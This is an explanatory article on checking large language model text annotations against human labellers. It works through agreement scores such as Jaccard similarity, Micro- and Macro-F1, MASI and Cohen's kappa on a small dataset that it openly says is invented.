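# Validating LLM Annotators Against Human Labellers: Agreement Scores, Confidence Intervals and the Human Benchmark

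## The annotation task and a small example dataset

Text annotation means assigning labels from a fixed list to pieces of text so that a researcher can count and compare them. Political scientists label speeches and manifestos, education researchers label what teachers and pupils write, and companies that run chatbots label the messages their users send. The person or model that assigns the labels is an annotator (many authors write "coder"), and each unit to label, such as one message, is an item. For decades the annotators were people, often trained students or paid online workers. Since about 2022, researchers have increasingly used large language models (LLMs) instead. To check an LLM's labels, researchers usually have people label a sample of the same items and measure how closely the model's labels match theirs.

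### Why models label text, and why people check the labels

Researchers use LLM annotators mainly because of scale. Human annotation is slow and expensive, whereas Haman (2026) found in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* that several of the best low-cost models could label 50,000 short posts for a few dollars. In *Programming by Chat* (2026), a study of how software developers use AI coding assistants, a small OpenAI model labelled all 76,231 user messages. For a single analysis, Anthropic drew 4,459,238 conversations with its Claude chatbot from thirteen days in April 2025.

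Privacy is another reason to use an LLM annotator. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a model to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations without anyone reading the messages. They therefore had no human labels to compare with the model's, so they tested their prompts on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose users had agreed to share them. This check is only reliable to the extent that the two sets of users are similar.

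Labels need checking because researchers usually draw further conclusions from them. A researcher might label manifestos to test whether one party takes more right-wing economic positions than another. If the model mislabels one party's texts more often than the other's, the test can show a false difference or miss a real one. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 models, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses for which they also had human labels. With the best models they tried, about 31% of the hypotheses led to a different conclusion than the human labels supported. Stronger models now exist, and the risk fell as labelling accuracy rose, so the figure is probably lower today. Still, every model they tested led to some wrong conclusions. They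 also reviewed 93 papers on LLM annotation. Of the 85 that recommended it under at least some conditions, 48 disregarded validation.

### The codebook

A codebook is the fixed list of labels, with their definitions and the rules for applying them. Menzner and Leidner (2026) say in *Multi-Label Agreement* that a codebook should describe each label clearly and give examples and counterexamples that distinguish it from similar labels. Writing one usually takes several rounds of trial annotation and revision.

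When the annotator is a model, the codebook also serves as the prompt. *Programming by Chat* revised its codebook over four rounds. From the second round on, the model applied the current draft to every message, and the researchers then read 40 random messages from each subcategory. The finished codebook became the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the text. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada et al., 2026) gave six models and 34 crowd workers the same written definitions for labelling election posts.

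For a fair comparison, the human annotators and the model should receive the same instructions. People who discuss hard cases together develop rules that aren't in the codebook, so the model never receives them. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) avoided this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, which replicated classification tasks from 14 political science studies. The three of them served as the human annotators and did not discuss any difficult texts. They acknowledge that a team with the usual training would probably have agreed more often.

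One of their experiments shows how much the codebook affects agreement. Their first codebook for a task about an adversary's domestic politics was vague. They rewrote it with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases, and then labelled the same texts again. Agreement among the three humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Practice may explain part of that rise, since the same people were labelling the same texts a second time, but it cannot explain why models, including most of the recent ones, also moved closer to the humans under the new codebook. Two small, older models did worse, perhaps because they could not handle the longer instructions.

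### Tasks with several labels per item

In a single-label task, every item gets exactly one label. One of Chatterji and colleagues' classifiers, for example, put each message into one of 24 categories. In a multi-label task, an item may receive any number of labels, including none. *Programming by Chat* needed this format because a developer's message often does several things, such as reporting an error and asking for a new feature. Multi-label codebooks can be long. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, used 72 codes for messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform, and the average message received two.

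A much smaller task will serve for the calculations from here on. It is invented, both the messages and the labels. Two humans and one model label eight messages to a chatbot, using a codebook of five labels:

- F: the user asks for facts
- W: the user wants help with writing
- A: the user wants advice
- E: the user expresses emotion
- C: the message concerns computer code

| Item | Message | Human 1 | Human 2 | Model |
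|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What year did the Suez Canal open? | F | F | F |
| 2 | Make this cover letter sound less desperate, or should I start again? | W | W, A | W |
| 3 | My flatmate has stopped paying rent and I'm furious. What do I do? | A, E | A | A, E |
| 4 | Why does this Python loop never stop? | C | C | C, F |
| 5 | How long does a sprained ankle take to heal, and can I run on it? | F, A | F | A |
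| 6 | I failed my driving test again and I feel useless. | E | A, E | A |
| 7 | Write a toast for my parents' anniversary. | W | W | W |
| 8 | What does a 404 error mean? | F | C | F, C |

The humans differ on five of the eight messages, and none of the differences looks like carelessness. Human 2 read the driving-test message as a request for advice, and Human 1 did not. They share no label on message 8, because a question about a web error is both a request for a fact and a question about computing. A codebook with a rule for such cases would have settled that disagreement.

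### From label sets to yes/no cells

To compare annotators, we write each annotator's labels for an item as a vector of *k* zeros and ones, where *k* is the number of labels in the codebook and a one means the annotator assigned that label. This follows Menzner and Leidner's definition of the multi-label task. With the labels in the order F, W, A, E, C, Human 1's answer to message 3 is (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) and Human 2's is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). A zero is also a decision, because the annotator could have assigned the label and did not.

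Eight messages and five labels make 40 cells per annotator. (Liu and colleagues' 2,560 messages and 72 codes make 184,320.) Laying the two humans' answers over each other gives this table, in which a dash means that neither assigned the label:

| Item | F | W | A | E | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | – | both | Human 2 | – | – |
| 3 | – | – | both | Human 1 | – |
| 4 | – | – | – | – | both |
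| 5 | both | – | Human 1 | – | – |
| 6 | – | – | Human 2 | both | – |
| 7 | – | both | – | – | – |
| 8 | Human 1 | – | – | – | Human 2 |

Every cell falls into one of four groups. Their names come from the testing of classifiers against known answers, so one annotator has to play the part of the known answers, the reference. With Human 1 as the reference, the counts are:

| Name | Human 1 | Human 2 | Cells |
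|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | yes | yes | 7 |
| False positive | no | yes | 3 |
| False negative | yes | no | 3 |
| True negative | no | no | 27 |

"False" here means only "differs from the reference". If Human 2 becomes the reference, each false positive becomes a false negative and vice versa, while the true positives and true negatives stay the same. The developers of *RLIMS-P*, a tool that finds mentions of a protein modification in scientific abstracts, relied on this when they compared two human curators. They treated one curator's annotations as the gold standard and scored the other's against them, noting that the overall score would be the same with the roles exchanged. When the second annotator is a model, it is easy to forget that a false positive is only a disagreement with the reference. The model's F on message 4 is a false positive against either human, even though the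 message asks why a loop never stops, which is arguably a request for a fact.

Of the 34 cells on which the humans match, 27 are shared blanks. An annotator who assigned no labels would match Human 1 on 30 of the 40 cells, and would look nearly perfect on Liu and colleagues' codebook, where about 97% of the codes do not apply to a given message. Whether shared blanks should count depends on the task. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers with a checklist of possible defects, where an unticked box means the defect is absent. For chat messages, shared blanks mostly reflect the length of the list of codes, so researchers tend to prefer scores that leave out these true negatives, such as Jaccard similarity and Micro-F1.

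Another limitation of the cell table is that it treats the 40 answers as separate decisions, although annotators do not always make them separately. Wang and colleagues defined their five labels as independent yes/no questions, but Liu and colleagues observe that in their own codebook the choice of one code can depend on how the annotator has read another. On message 8, the humans differed on one choice, between F and C, but it appears as two mismatches in the table.

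### Reliability and validity

Annotation is reliable when annotators who apply the same codebook to the same items give the same labels. It is valid when the labels capture what the researcher set out to measure. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, illustrates reliability with two thermometers, a mercury one whose repeated readings stay within 0.1 °C and an infrared one whose readings vary by 0.4 °C. The mercury thermometer is more reliable, and it would still be more reliable if its scale were printed two degrees too high, even though every reading would then be wrong.

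Agreement studies measure reliability because validity usually can't be measured directly. There is no answer key for what a stranger meant by a message, and Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that they never observe the ground truth about their users' intentions. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, reasons that agreement among annotators is evidence that the process is reliable, and that a process has to be reliable before anyone can expect correct labels from it. Agreement is evidence of reliability only if the annotators follow written guidelines and work independently, since otherwise they may agree because they discussed the labels. Having one person label everything twice is not enough, because that person may remember the first round.

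Annotators can be consistent and still be wrong. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, compare such annotators to two witnesses who share a prejudice. In the example dataset, all three annotators gave message 1 the label F. If the sender already knew when the canal opened and was testing the chatbot, all three agreed on a label that misses the purpose of the message. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of tutoring transcripts, models agreed with one another more than with the human consensus and shared the same errors.

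Pushing hard for reliability can reduce validity. Nakamura and colleagues point to rules such as counting a keyword, which anyone can replicate exactly but which usually miss the concept. For example, label E would be perfectly reliable if it were assigned whenever a message contained the word "feel", but that rule would include message 6 and miss the furious tenant in message 3.

So when a model and a person disagree, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text and the codebook may allow both readings. Nakamura and colleagues stress that comparing labels alone cannot separate these causes. In message 5, for example, Human 1 assigned F and A, Human 2 assigned only F, and the model assigned only A. The model was entirely wrong when scored against Human 2, but when scored against Human 1 it found one of the two labels, as Human 2 did.

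### What a validation has to answer

Model–human agreement is the average score between the model and each human annotator. It is hard to interpret without human–human agreement, the average score between pairs of humans on the same items. For example, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) had a model judge whether a chatbot had completed the user's task. On Cohen's kappa, another score that corrects for chance, the model reached only 0.29 with one human and 0.12 with the other. The two humans reached only 0.25 with each other, which suggests that the problem was the label rather than the model. Many of the conversations marked "incomplete" turned out to contain no task to complete, for instance because the user had typed only "Hi". The paper kept the label but treated it as a rough sign of how concrete the request was.

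*Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) uses the two comparisons for different purposes. The study first measured agreement between trained reviewers to find out whether people could apply the codebook consistently, and only then audited the model's labels against labels that humans had confirmed.

Both numbers come from a sample, so a validation must also establish how uncertain they are. Eight messages are far too few for precise estimates. If Human 2 had labelled message 8 as F instead of C, the humans would have shared eight assignments instead of seven, and their mismatched cells would have dropped by a third, from six to four.

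The researcher can then accept or reject the model, rewrite the codebook and test again, drop a label, or keep human annotators for the labels that cause trouble. In the example, the troublesome label would be A, which accounts for three of the humans' six mismatched cells. Anthropic kept revising its definitions and prompts until the model and its human labellers agreed more than 80% of the time. Others would set a different threshold. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) complain in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that the field has no established criterion for accepting or rejecting a model, and that many studies using LLM labels never explicitly measure agreement with humans.

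## Scoring overlap with Jaccard similarity and Micro-F1

A threshold like Anthropic's 80% is easier or harder to meet depending on how the researcher counts agreement. The two humans in the example agree on 34 of the 40 yes/no cells, or 85%. If their whole label sets have to match, they agree on only three of the eight messages, or 38%. Jaccard similarity and Micro-F1 usually fall between these figures, because they give credit for partial overlap but none for labels that neither human applied.

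### Jaccard similarity

For one message, Jaccard similarity is the number of labels both annotators gave it, divided by the number that either gave. If S and T are the two label sets, then

J(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

On message 3, Human 1 gave A and E and Human 2 gave only A. They share one label out of two, so the message scores 1/2. The score for a dataset is the average over its messages.

| Message | Human 1 and Human 2 | Human 1 and model | Human 2 and model |
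|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Mean** | **0.625** | **0.688** | **0.563** |

The model agrees more with Human 1 than with Human 2. Its average score with the two is 0.625, the same as the humans' score with each other.

### Micro-F1

To compute Micro-F1, the researcher pools the cells of all the messages and divides twice the number of shared assignments by all the assignments both annotators made. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN),

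F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The true positives count twice in the denominator because each shared label is on both annotators' lists. The humans assigned ten labels each and shared seven, so their Micro-F1 is 14/20 = 0.70. The model assigned eleven labels and shared eight with Human 1, which gives 16/21 = 0.762, and seven with Human 2, which gives 14/21 = 0.667.

The model's average Micro-F1 is 0.714, against 0.70 for the humans, so the model is slightly ahead on the same labels that produced a tie on Jaccard similarity. That gap is meaningless on eight messages, but on a larger sample it might look like a real difference, which is a good reason to choose the metric before seeing the scores.

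Statisticians call the same formula the Dice or Sørensen coefficient, and medical researchers call it positive specific agreement. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) used it under the medical name for 24 emotion and sentiment labels on Polish texts. The two human annotators scored 0.791 with each other, and the model scored 0.818 with one and 0.803 with the other. The humans mostly corrected the model's labels instead of labelling from scratch, so all three figures are probably too high.

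### How the two scores are related

Jaccard similarity can also be pooled. The humans share seven assignments, and there are thirteen that at least one of them made, so their pooled Jaccard is 7/13 = 0.538. This number follows directly from their Micro-F1. Subtracting F1 from 2 gives

2 − F = (2TP + 2FP + 2FN) / (2TP + FP + FN)

and dividing F by this cancels the common denominator:

F / (2 − F) = TP / (TP + FP + FN) = J

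For the humans, 0.70/1.30 = 0.538. In the other direction, F = 2J/(1 + J), a relation that *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) gives for "intersection over union", another name for Jaccard. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, point out that the two scores always rise together, so they rank annotators in the same order. They prefer Jaccard because it is a proportion, the share of assignments made by at least one annotator that were made by both. Either score will do as long as the reader knows which one it is, because a threshold of 0.70 is much harder to reach on pooled Jaccard than on Micro-F1.

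The mean Jaccard from the table is different, because every message has equal weight in it however many labels it carries. It can therefore rank annotators differently from Micro-F1. Suppose that two new annotators, P and Q, label three messages and a researcher compares them with a human:

| Message | Human | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| What year did the Suez Canal open? | F | F | F |
| Why does this Python loop never stop? | C | C | F |
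| I've lost my job and I'm in pieces. How much notice am I owed, should I appeal, and can you draft the letter? | F, W, A, E | A | F, W, A, E |
| **Mean Jaccard** | | **0.75** | **0.67** |
| **Micro-F1** | | **0.67** | **0.83** |

P labels two messages correctly but finds only one of the four labels on the long one. Q labels the long message correctly but mislabels the question about Python. P scores higher on mean Jaccard, which gives each of the three messages equal weight. Q scores higher on Micro-F1 because the long message supplies four of the human's six label assignments. Mean Jaccard suits studies that draw conclusions about individual messages, and Micro-F1 suits studies that count labels across the whole collection.

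Software offers all of these variants, so "we computed Jaccard similarity" doesn't specify which one was used. The documentation for *jaccard_score*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn, has an example with two items and three labels. Averaging over items gives 0.583, pooling gives 0.6 and averaging over labels gives 0.667.

Jaccard and F1 also differ in a way that matters only when the scores are used as distances, for example to map which annotators resemble each other. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) notes that one minus Jaccard behaves like a proper distance, while one minus F1 does not. For the label sets {F}, {W} and {F, W}, one minus F1 puts {F, W} 1/3 away from each of the others but puts {F} and {W} 1 apart, so going from {F} to {W} through {F, W} is shorter than going directly. With Jaccard, the two steps are 1/2 each and add up to 1, the same as the direct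 distance.

### Precision, recall and the number of labels

Micro-F1 is symmetric because swapping which labels serve as the reference turns false positives into false negatives and vice versa, and the formula uses only their sum. A researcher can therefore score a model against a person without treating either one's labels as the truth.

Precision and recall do depend on which annotator is the reference. Precision is the share of an annotator's labels that the reference also gave, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of the reference's labels that the annotator also gave, TP / (TP + FN). F1 is their harmonic mean. With Human 1 as the reference, the model's precision is 8/11 = 0.727 and its recall is 8/10 = 0.80. With the model as the reference, the two values swap.

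Recall divided by precision equals the number of labels the annotator assigned divided by the number the reference assigned, because the true positives cancel. The annotator over-labels relative to the reference if this ratio is above 1 and under-labels if it is below 1. The model's ratio is 11/10, whichever human is the reference. The humans assigned ten labels each, so their precision and recall against each other are equal, at 0.70.

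Real differences can be much larger. *Universal NER v2* (2026) gave models the guidelines that its human annotators had used for marking names in text. On one English dataset, the humans marked 682 entities and GPT marked 1,262, which suggests that GPT also marked things that are not names, such as generic references to organisations. Even if GPT had found every entity the humans marked, its F1 could not have exceeded 2 × 682 / (682 + 1,262) = 0.70. In Hebrew and Korean, the models marked 30–60% fewer entities than the humans. GPT-4o also under-labelled the teachers' messages in the study by Liu and colleagues, with a precision of 50.1% and a recall of 27.0%.

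Human annotators under-label too. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled more than 10,000 texts for attributes of the speaker, such as being vegetarian. An expert later reviewed a set of disputed texts. Against the expert's final labels, the original annotators had precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels, but recall was often only around 0.5. They had missed, for instance, an Italian speaker who complained that something didn't look vegetarian. Recall on the undisputed texts was probably better. Still, when a model appears to over-label against a single human, some of its extra labels may be ones the human overlooked.

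Recall should not be reported alone, because an annotator can raise it by assigning more labels. An annotator who marked every post as speculation, for example, would have a recall of 1 for that label. Wang and colleagues report recall between 0.68 for satire and 0.90 for speculation, with human labels as the reference.

### When every item has exactly one label

In a single-label task, Micro-F1 is the same as accuracy, the share of items on which the two annotators chose the same label. Each disagreement produces one false positive for the label the annotator chose and one false negative for the reference label. Each annotator assigns N labels to N items, so F1 = 2TP / 2N = TP / N. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that micro-averaged precision and recall also equal accuracy. Mean Jaccard equals accuracy here too, since every item scores 0 or 1,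 but pooled Jaccard is 0.667 when accuracy is 0.80.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) used a model to extract the position taken in each part of an AI system's output, and reports a Micro-F1 of 0.952 against people's answers. Each part takes one position, so this should mean that the model and the people agreed on about 95% of the parts. In a multi-label task, the same score would not give the share of items on which they agreed.

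"Accuracy" is ambiguous when items can have several labels. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) defines it over cells, so the two humans score 0.85. Other researchers use "multilabel accuracy" to mean mean Jaccard, on which they score 0.625.

### Items that neither annotator labelled

If both annotators leave an item blank, its Jaccard similarity is 0/0, which is undefined, so the researcher has to decide how to treat it. Suppose two more messages, "Thanks!" and "ok", join the example and both humans leave them blank. The humans' mean Jaccard rises from 0.625 to 0.70 if a shared blank scores 1, falls to 0.50 if it scores 0, and stays at 0.625 if the researcher excludes such items.

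Published work differs on how to score items that both annotators leave unlabelled. *Seq2Emo for Multi-label Emotion Classification Based on Latent Variable Chains Transformation* (2019) and *LABSHIELD* (2026), a benchmark on laboratory safety, both explicitly score them as 1. Scikit-learn scores them as 0 by default, with a warning, which is hard to defend for agreement studies because it treats two annotators who made the same decision as if they completely disagreed. A score of 1 makes sense when the codebook allows an item to have no label and the annotators actually considered that option, while excluding the items makes sense when the study is only about the labels people do assign.

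The score can depend heavily on how you count comparisons where both annotators selected nothing. *Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026) asked people to link phrases in car adverts to entries in a catalogue of features. In 24 of 118 comparisons between two humans, both had linked nothing. The paper counts these as 1 and reports a mean Dice score (F1 computed for each phrase and then averaged) of 0.686. Leaving them out would lower the mean to about 0.61, and counting them as 0 would lower it to about 0.48. Datasets often contain many blank items. In Wang and colleagues' collection of election posts, 40% ended up with no label.

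Micro-F1 doesn't raise this question, because a shared blank adds nothing to any of its counts. Adding "Thanks!" and "ok" to the example leaves it at 0.70. That is a drawback if recognising that no label applies is part of the task. In one dataset within *LexGLUE* (2021), a benchmark for legal language, 95.5% of the examples have no label, so LexGLUE adds a "no label" category when it scores answers. With that category, each human makes twelve assignments on the ten messages, nine of which they share, and their Micro-F1 becomes 0.75. However, the extra category would also give a score of about 0.95 to an annotator who left every example in that dataset blank.

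### Rare labels and Macro-F1

Pooling gives frequent labels most of the weight. Suppose two annotators give F to the same 90 messages, and each gives E to ten messages, with no overlap. Their Micro-F1 is 180/200 = 0.90, although their F1 for emotion is 0. Macro-F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores, is 0.50.

For the two humans in the example, the calculation is:

| Label | Human 1 assigned | Human 2 assigned | Shared | F1 |
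|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| W | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.40 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| **Mean** | | | | **0.707** |

This is almost the same as their Micro-F1 because the five labels are about equally common. The separate scores are more useful than the mean here, since they show that the humans agree on requests for writing and mostly disagree on requests for advice.

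F1 scores can differ more when label frequencies differ more. Langner and colleagues trained several small models to reproduce a large model's emotion labels. The small models reached an F1 of about 0.96 on "understandable", a very common label, but ranged from 0.00 to 0.43 on "calm", which was rare. A micro average would mostly reflect common labels like "understandable".

Macro-F1 has the opposite weakness, because a rare label can change it a lot. Human 2 and the model each used E once, on different messages, so their F1 for that label is 0, which lowers their Macro-F1 to 0.613. The model's Macro-F1 with Human 1 is 0.76, so its average over the two humans is 0.687, below the humans' 0.707. On the same labels, the model therefore scores the same as the humans on mean Jaccard, higher on Micro-F1 and lower on Macro-F1.

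Two formulas share the name Macro-F1. One is the average in the table. The other averages precision and recall separately over labels, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. For the two humans, the second formula gives 0.750 instead of 0.707. According to Opitz, the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5, so researchers should report which one they used.

The list of labels also affects the scores. If the codebook had a sixth label that nobody used, its F1 would be 0/0, and counting that as 0 would lower the humans' Macro-F1 from 0.707 to 0.589. Merging labels usually raises agreement. If F and C became one label for requests for information, the humans would match on message 8, and their mean Jaccard would rise to 0.75. *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (2026) found the same pattern in a large codebook that groups codes into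 categories and broader domains. The study recommends reporting agreement at each level, because agreement on domains overstates how reliably people apply individual codes.

### Exact match and MASI

Exact match is the share of items on which the two label sets are identical. The humans match exactly on messages 1, 4 and 7, so they score 3/8 = 0.375. The score is easy to explain but very strict, because one extra or missing choice breaks a match, especially when there are many options. In the car study, annotators chose from about 16 catalogue entries for each phrase, and some entries named the same feature. Pairs of humans matched exactly only 52.5% of the time.

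MASI, short for "measuring agreement on set-valued items", lies between exact match and Jaccard. Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, multiplies the Jaccard similarity of two label sets by a weight that depends on how the sets differ:

| Relation between the two sets | Weight |
|---|---|
| Identical | 1 |
| One contains the other | 2/3 |
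| They overlap, but each has a label the other lacks | 1/3 |
| No label in common | 0 |

Under MASI, leaving out a label counts as less disagreement than replacing it with a different one. On message 3, Human 2 left out E, so the Jaccard score of 1/2 becomes a MASI score of 1/3. If Human 2 had answered A and F instead, Jaccard would be 1/3 and MASI only 1/9. In the example, every partial overlap between the humans involves only an omission. Three messages score 1, four score 1/3 and message 8 scores 0, for a mean MASI of 0.542.

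This leniency does not help an annotator who leaves an item blank. In the car study, the two humans' choices had nothing in common in 26 of the 118 comparisons. In 23 of those, one human had linked features that the other left unlinked, perhaps only because one was less thorough. Jaccard, Dice and MASI all score such a pair 0, the same as two annotators who chose contradictory features.

### Trivial baselines

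None of these scores corrects for chance. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha do, and alpha can use MASI to measure how far apart two label sets are. Menzner and Leidner simulated annotators who assigned labels randomly and independently of one another. When each label applied to 20% of items, their MASI score averaged 0.35. When each applied to 80%, it averaged 0.79, higher than the 0.69 that fairly careful simulated annotators reached on the rarer labels.

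A researcher can also score an annotator who ignores the text, to see how much of a score is possible without reading it. An annotator who answers F to every message shares three assignments with Human 1. Together they make 8 + 10 = 18 assignments, so the Micro-F1 is (2 × 3)/18 = 0.33.

Other lazy strategies do better. Lipton and colleagues show that an annotator maximises expected F1 by assigning each label whose probability of applying is at least half the best achievable F1. Suppose an annotator knows only how often Human 1 uses each label. F applies to 3/8 of the messages, W, A and E to 1/4 each, and C to 1/8. The best strategy is to give every message F, W, A and E, which scores 18/42 = 0.43. Half of that is 0.21, so the three labels at 0.25 are worth including and C, at 0.125, is not.

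Lipton and colleagues prove that, for a single label, an annotator who knows nothing about the items maximises expected F1 by assigning the label to all of them. If the label applies to a share p of the items, this gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.67 for a label that applies to half of the items and 0.10 for one that applies to 5%. An F1 of 0.6 would therefore be poor for the common label but strong for the rare one.

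The table compares both lazy annotators with Human 2 and the model, using Human 1 as the reference throughout:

| Score against Human 1 | Human 2 | Model | Always F | Always F, W, A, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.000 |
| MASI | 0.542 | 0.625 | 0.292 | 0.188 |
| Mean Jaccard | 0.625 | 0.688 | 0.313 | 0.281 |
| Micro-F1 | 0.700 | 0.762 | 0.333 | 0.429 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.707 | 0.760 | 0.109 | 0.349 |

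Which lazy annotator scores higher depends on the metric, so a single fixed baseline can be too easy to beat. A validation should report the score of the best constant answer on the metric it uses, calculated on the same items as the model's score. Here, Human 2's Micro-F1 of 0.70 is 0.27 above the best constant answer's, and the model's is 0.33 above it.

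## Measuring agreement among the humans with Cohen's kappa

The two humans could agree on some labels by luck, as the annotator who always answers F does. Both use F, W and A fairly often, so they would sometimes choose the same label even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, estimates how much agreement luck alone would produce and scores only the agreement beyond it. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) describes many extensions of kappa, to larger groups of annotators and to other kinds of ratings.

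### Observed and expected agreement

Kappa combines observed and expected agreement. Observed agreement is the share of items on which the annotators made the same choice. Expected agreement is the share on which they would do so if each applied the label at their actual rate but ignored the text.

Label A marks a request for advice. Human 1 assigned it to two of the eight messages and Human 2 to three. Both assigned it to message 3, and neither assigned it to messages 1, 4, 7 or 8, so they agree on 5/8 = 0.625 of the messages. If they had assigned it at random at the same rates, both would have said yes with probability 2/8 × 3/8 = 6/64 and both would have said no with probability 6/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, so the expected agreement is 36/64 = 0.5625.

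The humans did better than chance by 0.625 − 0.5625 = 0.0625. Perfect agreement would have beaten chance by 1 − 0.5625 = 0.4375. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = 0.0625 / 0.4375 = 0.143

Kappa is 1 when the annotators agree on everything, 0 when they agree exactly as often as they would by labelling at random, and negative when they agree less often than that. On requests for advice, the humans' kappa was 1/7, or about 0.14, which means their agreement exceeded chance by one-seventh of the maximum possible amount.

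Expected agreement comes from an assumed model of random labelling, not from evidence that the annotators were guessing. Menzner and Leidner point out that the word "chance" hides this. Different models of random labelling give different coefficients, sometimes very different ones.

### One kappa for each label

Kappa assumes that each annotator puts each item into exactly one category. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (Silveira and Siqueira, 2022) describes the tables Cohen used to introduce kappa, in which two clinical psychologists classify patients as schizophrenic, neurotic or brain-damaged. The formula treats two answers as either the same or different, so it cannot count {A, E} and {A} as partly alike.

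A researcher could avoid this problem by treating each set of labels as a category. Five labels make 32 possible sets. The humans chose identical sets for three of the eight messages, or 0.375. The agreement expected by chance is 0.141, so kappa is 0.273. This version of kappa counts partial overlap as disagreement, and with a long codebook most combinations would occur once or never. The 72 codes in Liu and colleagues' study of teachers' messages allow 2⁷² combinations.

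The usual solution is to go back to the yes/no cells and calculate one kappa for each label:

| Label | Human 1 assigned | Human 2 assigned | Observed | Expected | Kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 2 | 0.875 | 0.563 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| W | 2 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.625 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| A | 2 | 3 | 0.625 | 0.563 | 0.143 | 0.714 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.688 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
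| C | 1 | 2 | 0.875 | 0.688 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| **Mean** | | | | | **0.611** | |

The last column shows the highest kappa the humans could have reached, given how often each of them used the label. Human 1 assigned F three times and Human 2 only twice, so they had to differ on at least one message, and kappa could not exceed 0.714. Cohen recommended dividing kappa by this maximum, but according to Silveira and Siqueira, researchers have largely forgotten this advice. Following it would give F, E and C a score of 1, which seems too generous, since using a label more often than a colleague is also a way of disagreeing. But the maximum helps to show why the humans disagreed. On F, E and C, the only difference was that one human used the label once more than the other. On A, they mostly chose different messages, which suggests that the codebook does not define a request for advice clearly enough.

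The mean of 0.611 gives every label the same weight, as Macro-F1 does. If neither human had ever used a label, its observed and expected agreement would both be 1 and its kappa would be 0/0, which is undefined. The researcher would then have to leave that label out of the mean and should report this.

### One kappa for all the cells

The other simple option is to pool all 40 cells and calculate a single kappa. The humans agree on 34 cells, or 0.85. Each of them marked 10 cells out of 40, so the expected agreement is 1/4 × 1/4 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 0.625, and

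κ = (0.85 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.60

The humans' pooled kappa is close to their mean kappa over labels because the five labels are about equally common. The two versions can still rank the model and the humans differently, as Micro-F1 and Macro-F1 did. The model's pooled kappa, averaged over the two humans, is 0.613, slightly above the humans' 0.60, but its mean kappa over labels is 0.585, slightly below the humans' 0.611.

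Pooling also assumes the same chance level for every label, so it rewards an annotator for favouring common labels. The annotator who answers F to everything marks eight cells. If those cells were spread at random over the table, they would share 8 × 10/40 = 2 assignments with Human 1. They share three because F is the label Human 1 uses most, so the pooled kappa is 0.143. On each label separately, this annotator's kappa is exactly 0. The inflation can be larger when the labels differ more in frequency, which is a good reason to prefer the per-label version when the aim is to correct for chance.

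### How kappa approaches F1

Pooled kappa is closely related to Micro-F1. Suppose two annotators mark n₁ and n₂ cells out of N, and share a of them. If they had placed their marks at random, they would share e = n₁n₂/N on average. They disagree on n₁ + n₂ − 2a cells, and at random they would disagree on n₁ + n₂ − 2e. Putting these into the formula for kappa, N cancels:

κ = (2a − 2e) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2e)

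Micro-F1 is 2a / (n₁ + n₂). Kappa is the same fraction with 2e, twice the overlap expected by chance, subtracted from the top and the bottom. For the two humans, e = 10 × 10/40 = 2.5, so Micro-F1 is 14/20 = 0.70 and kappa is (14 − 5)/(20 − 5) = 0.60.

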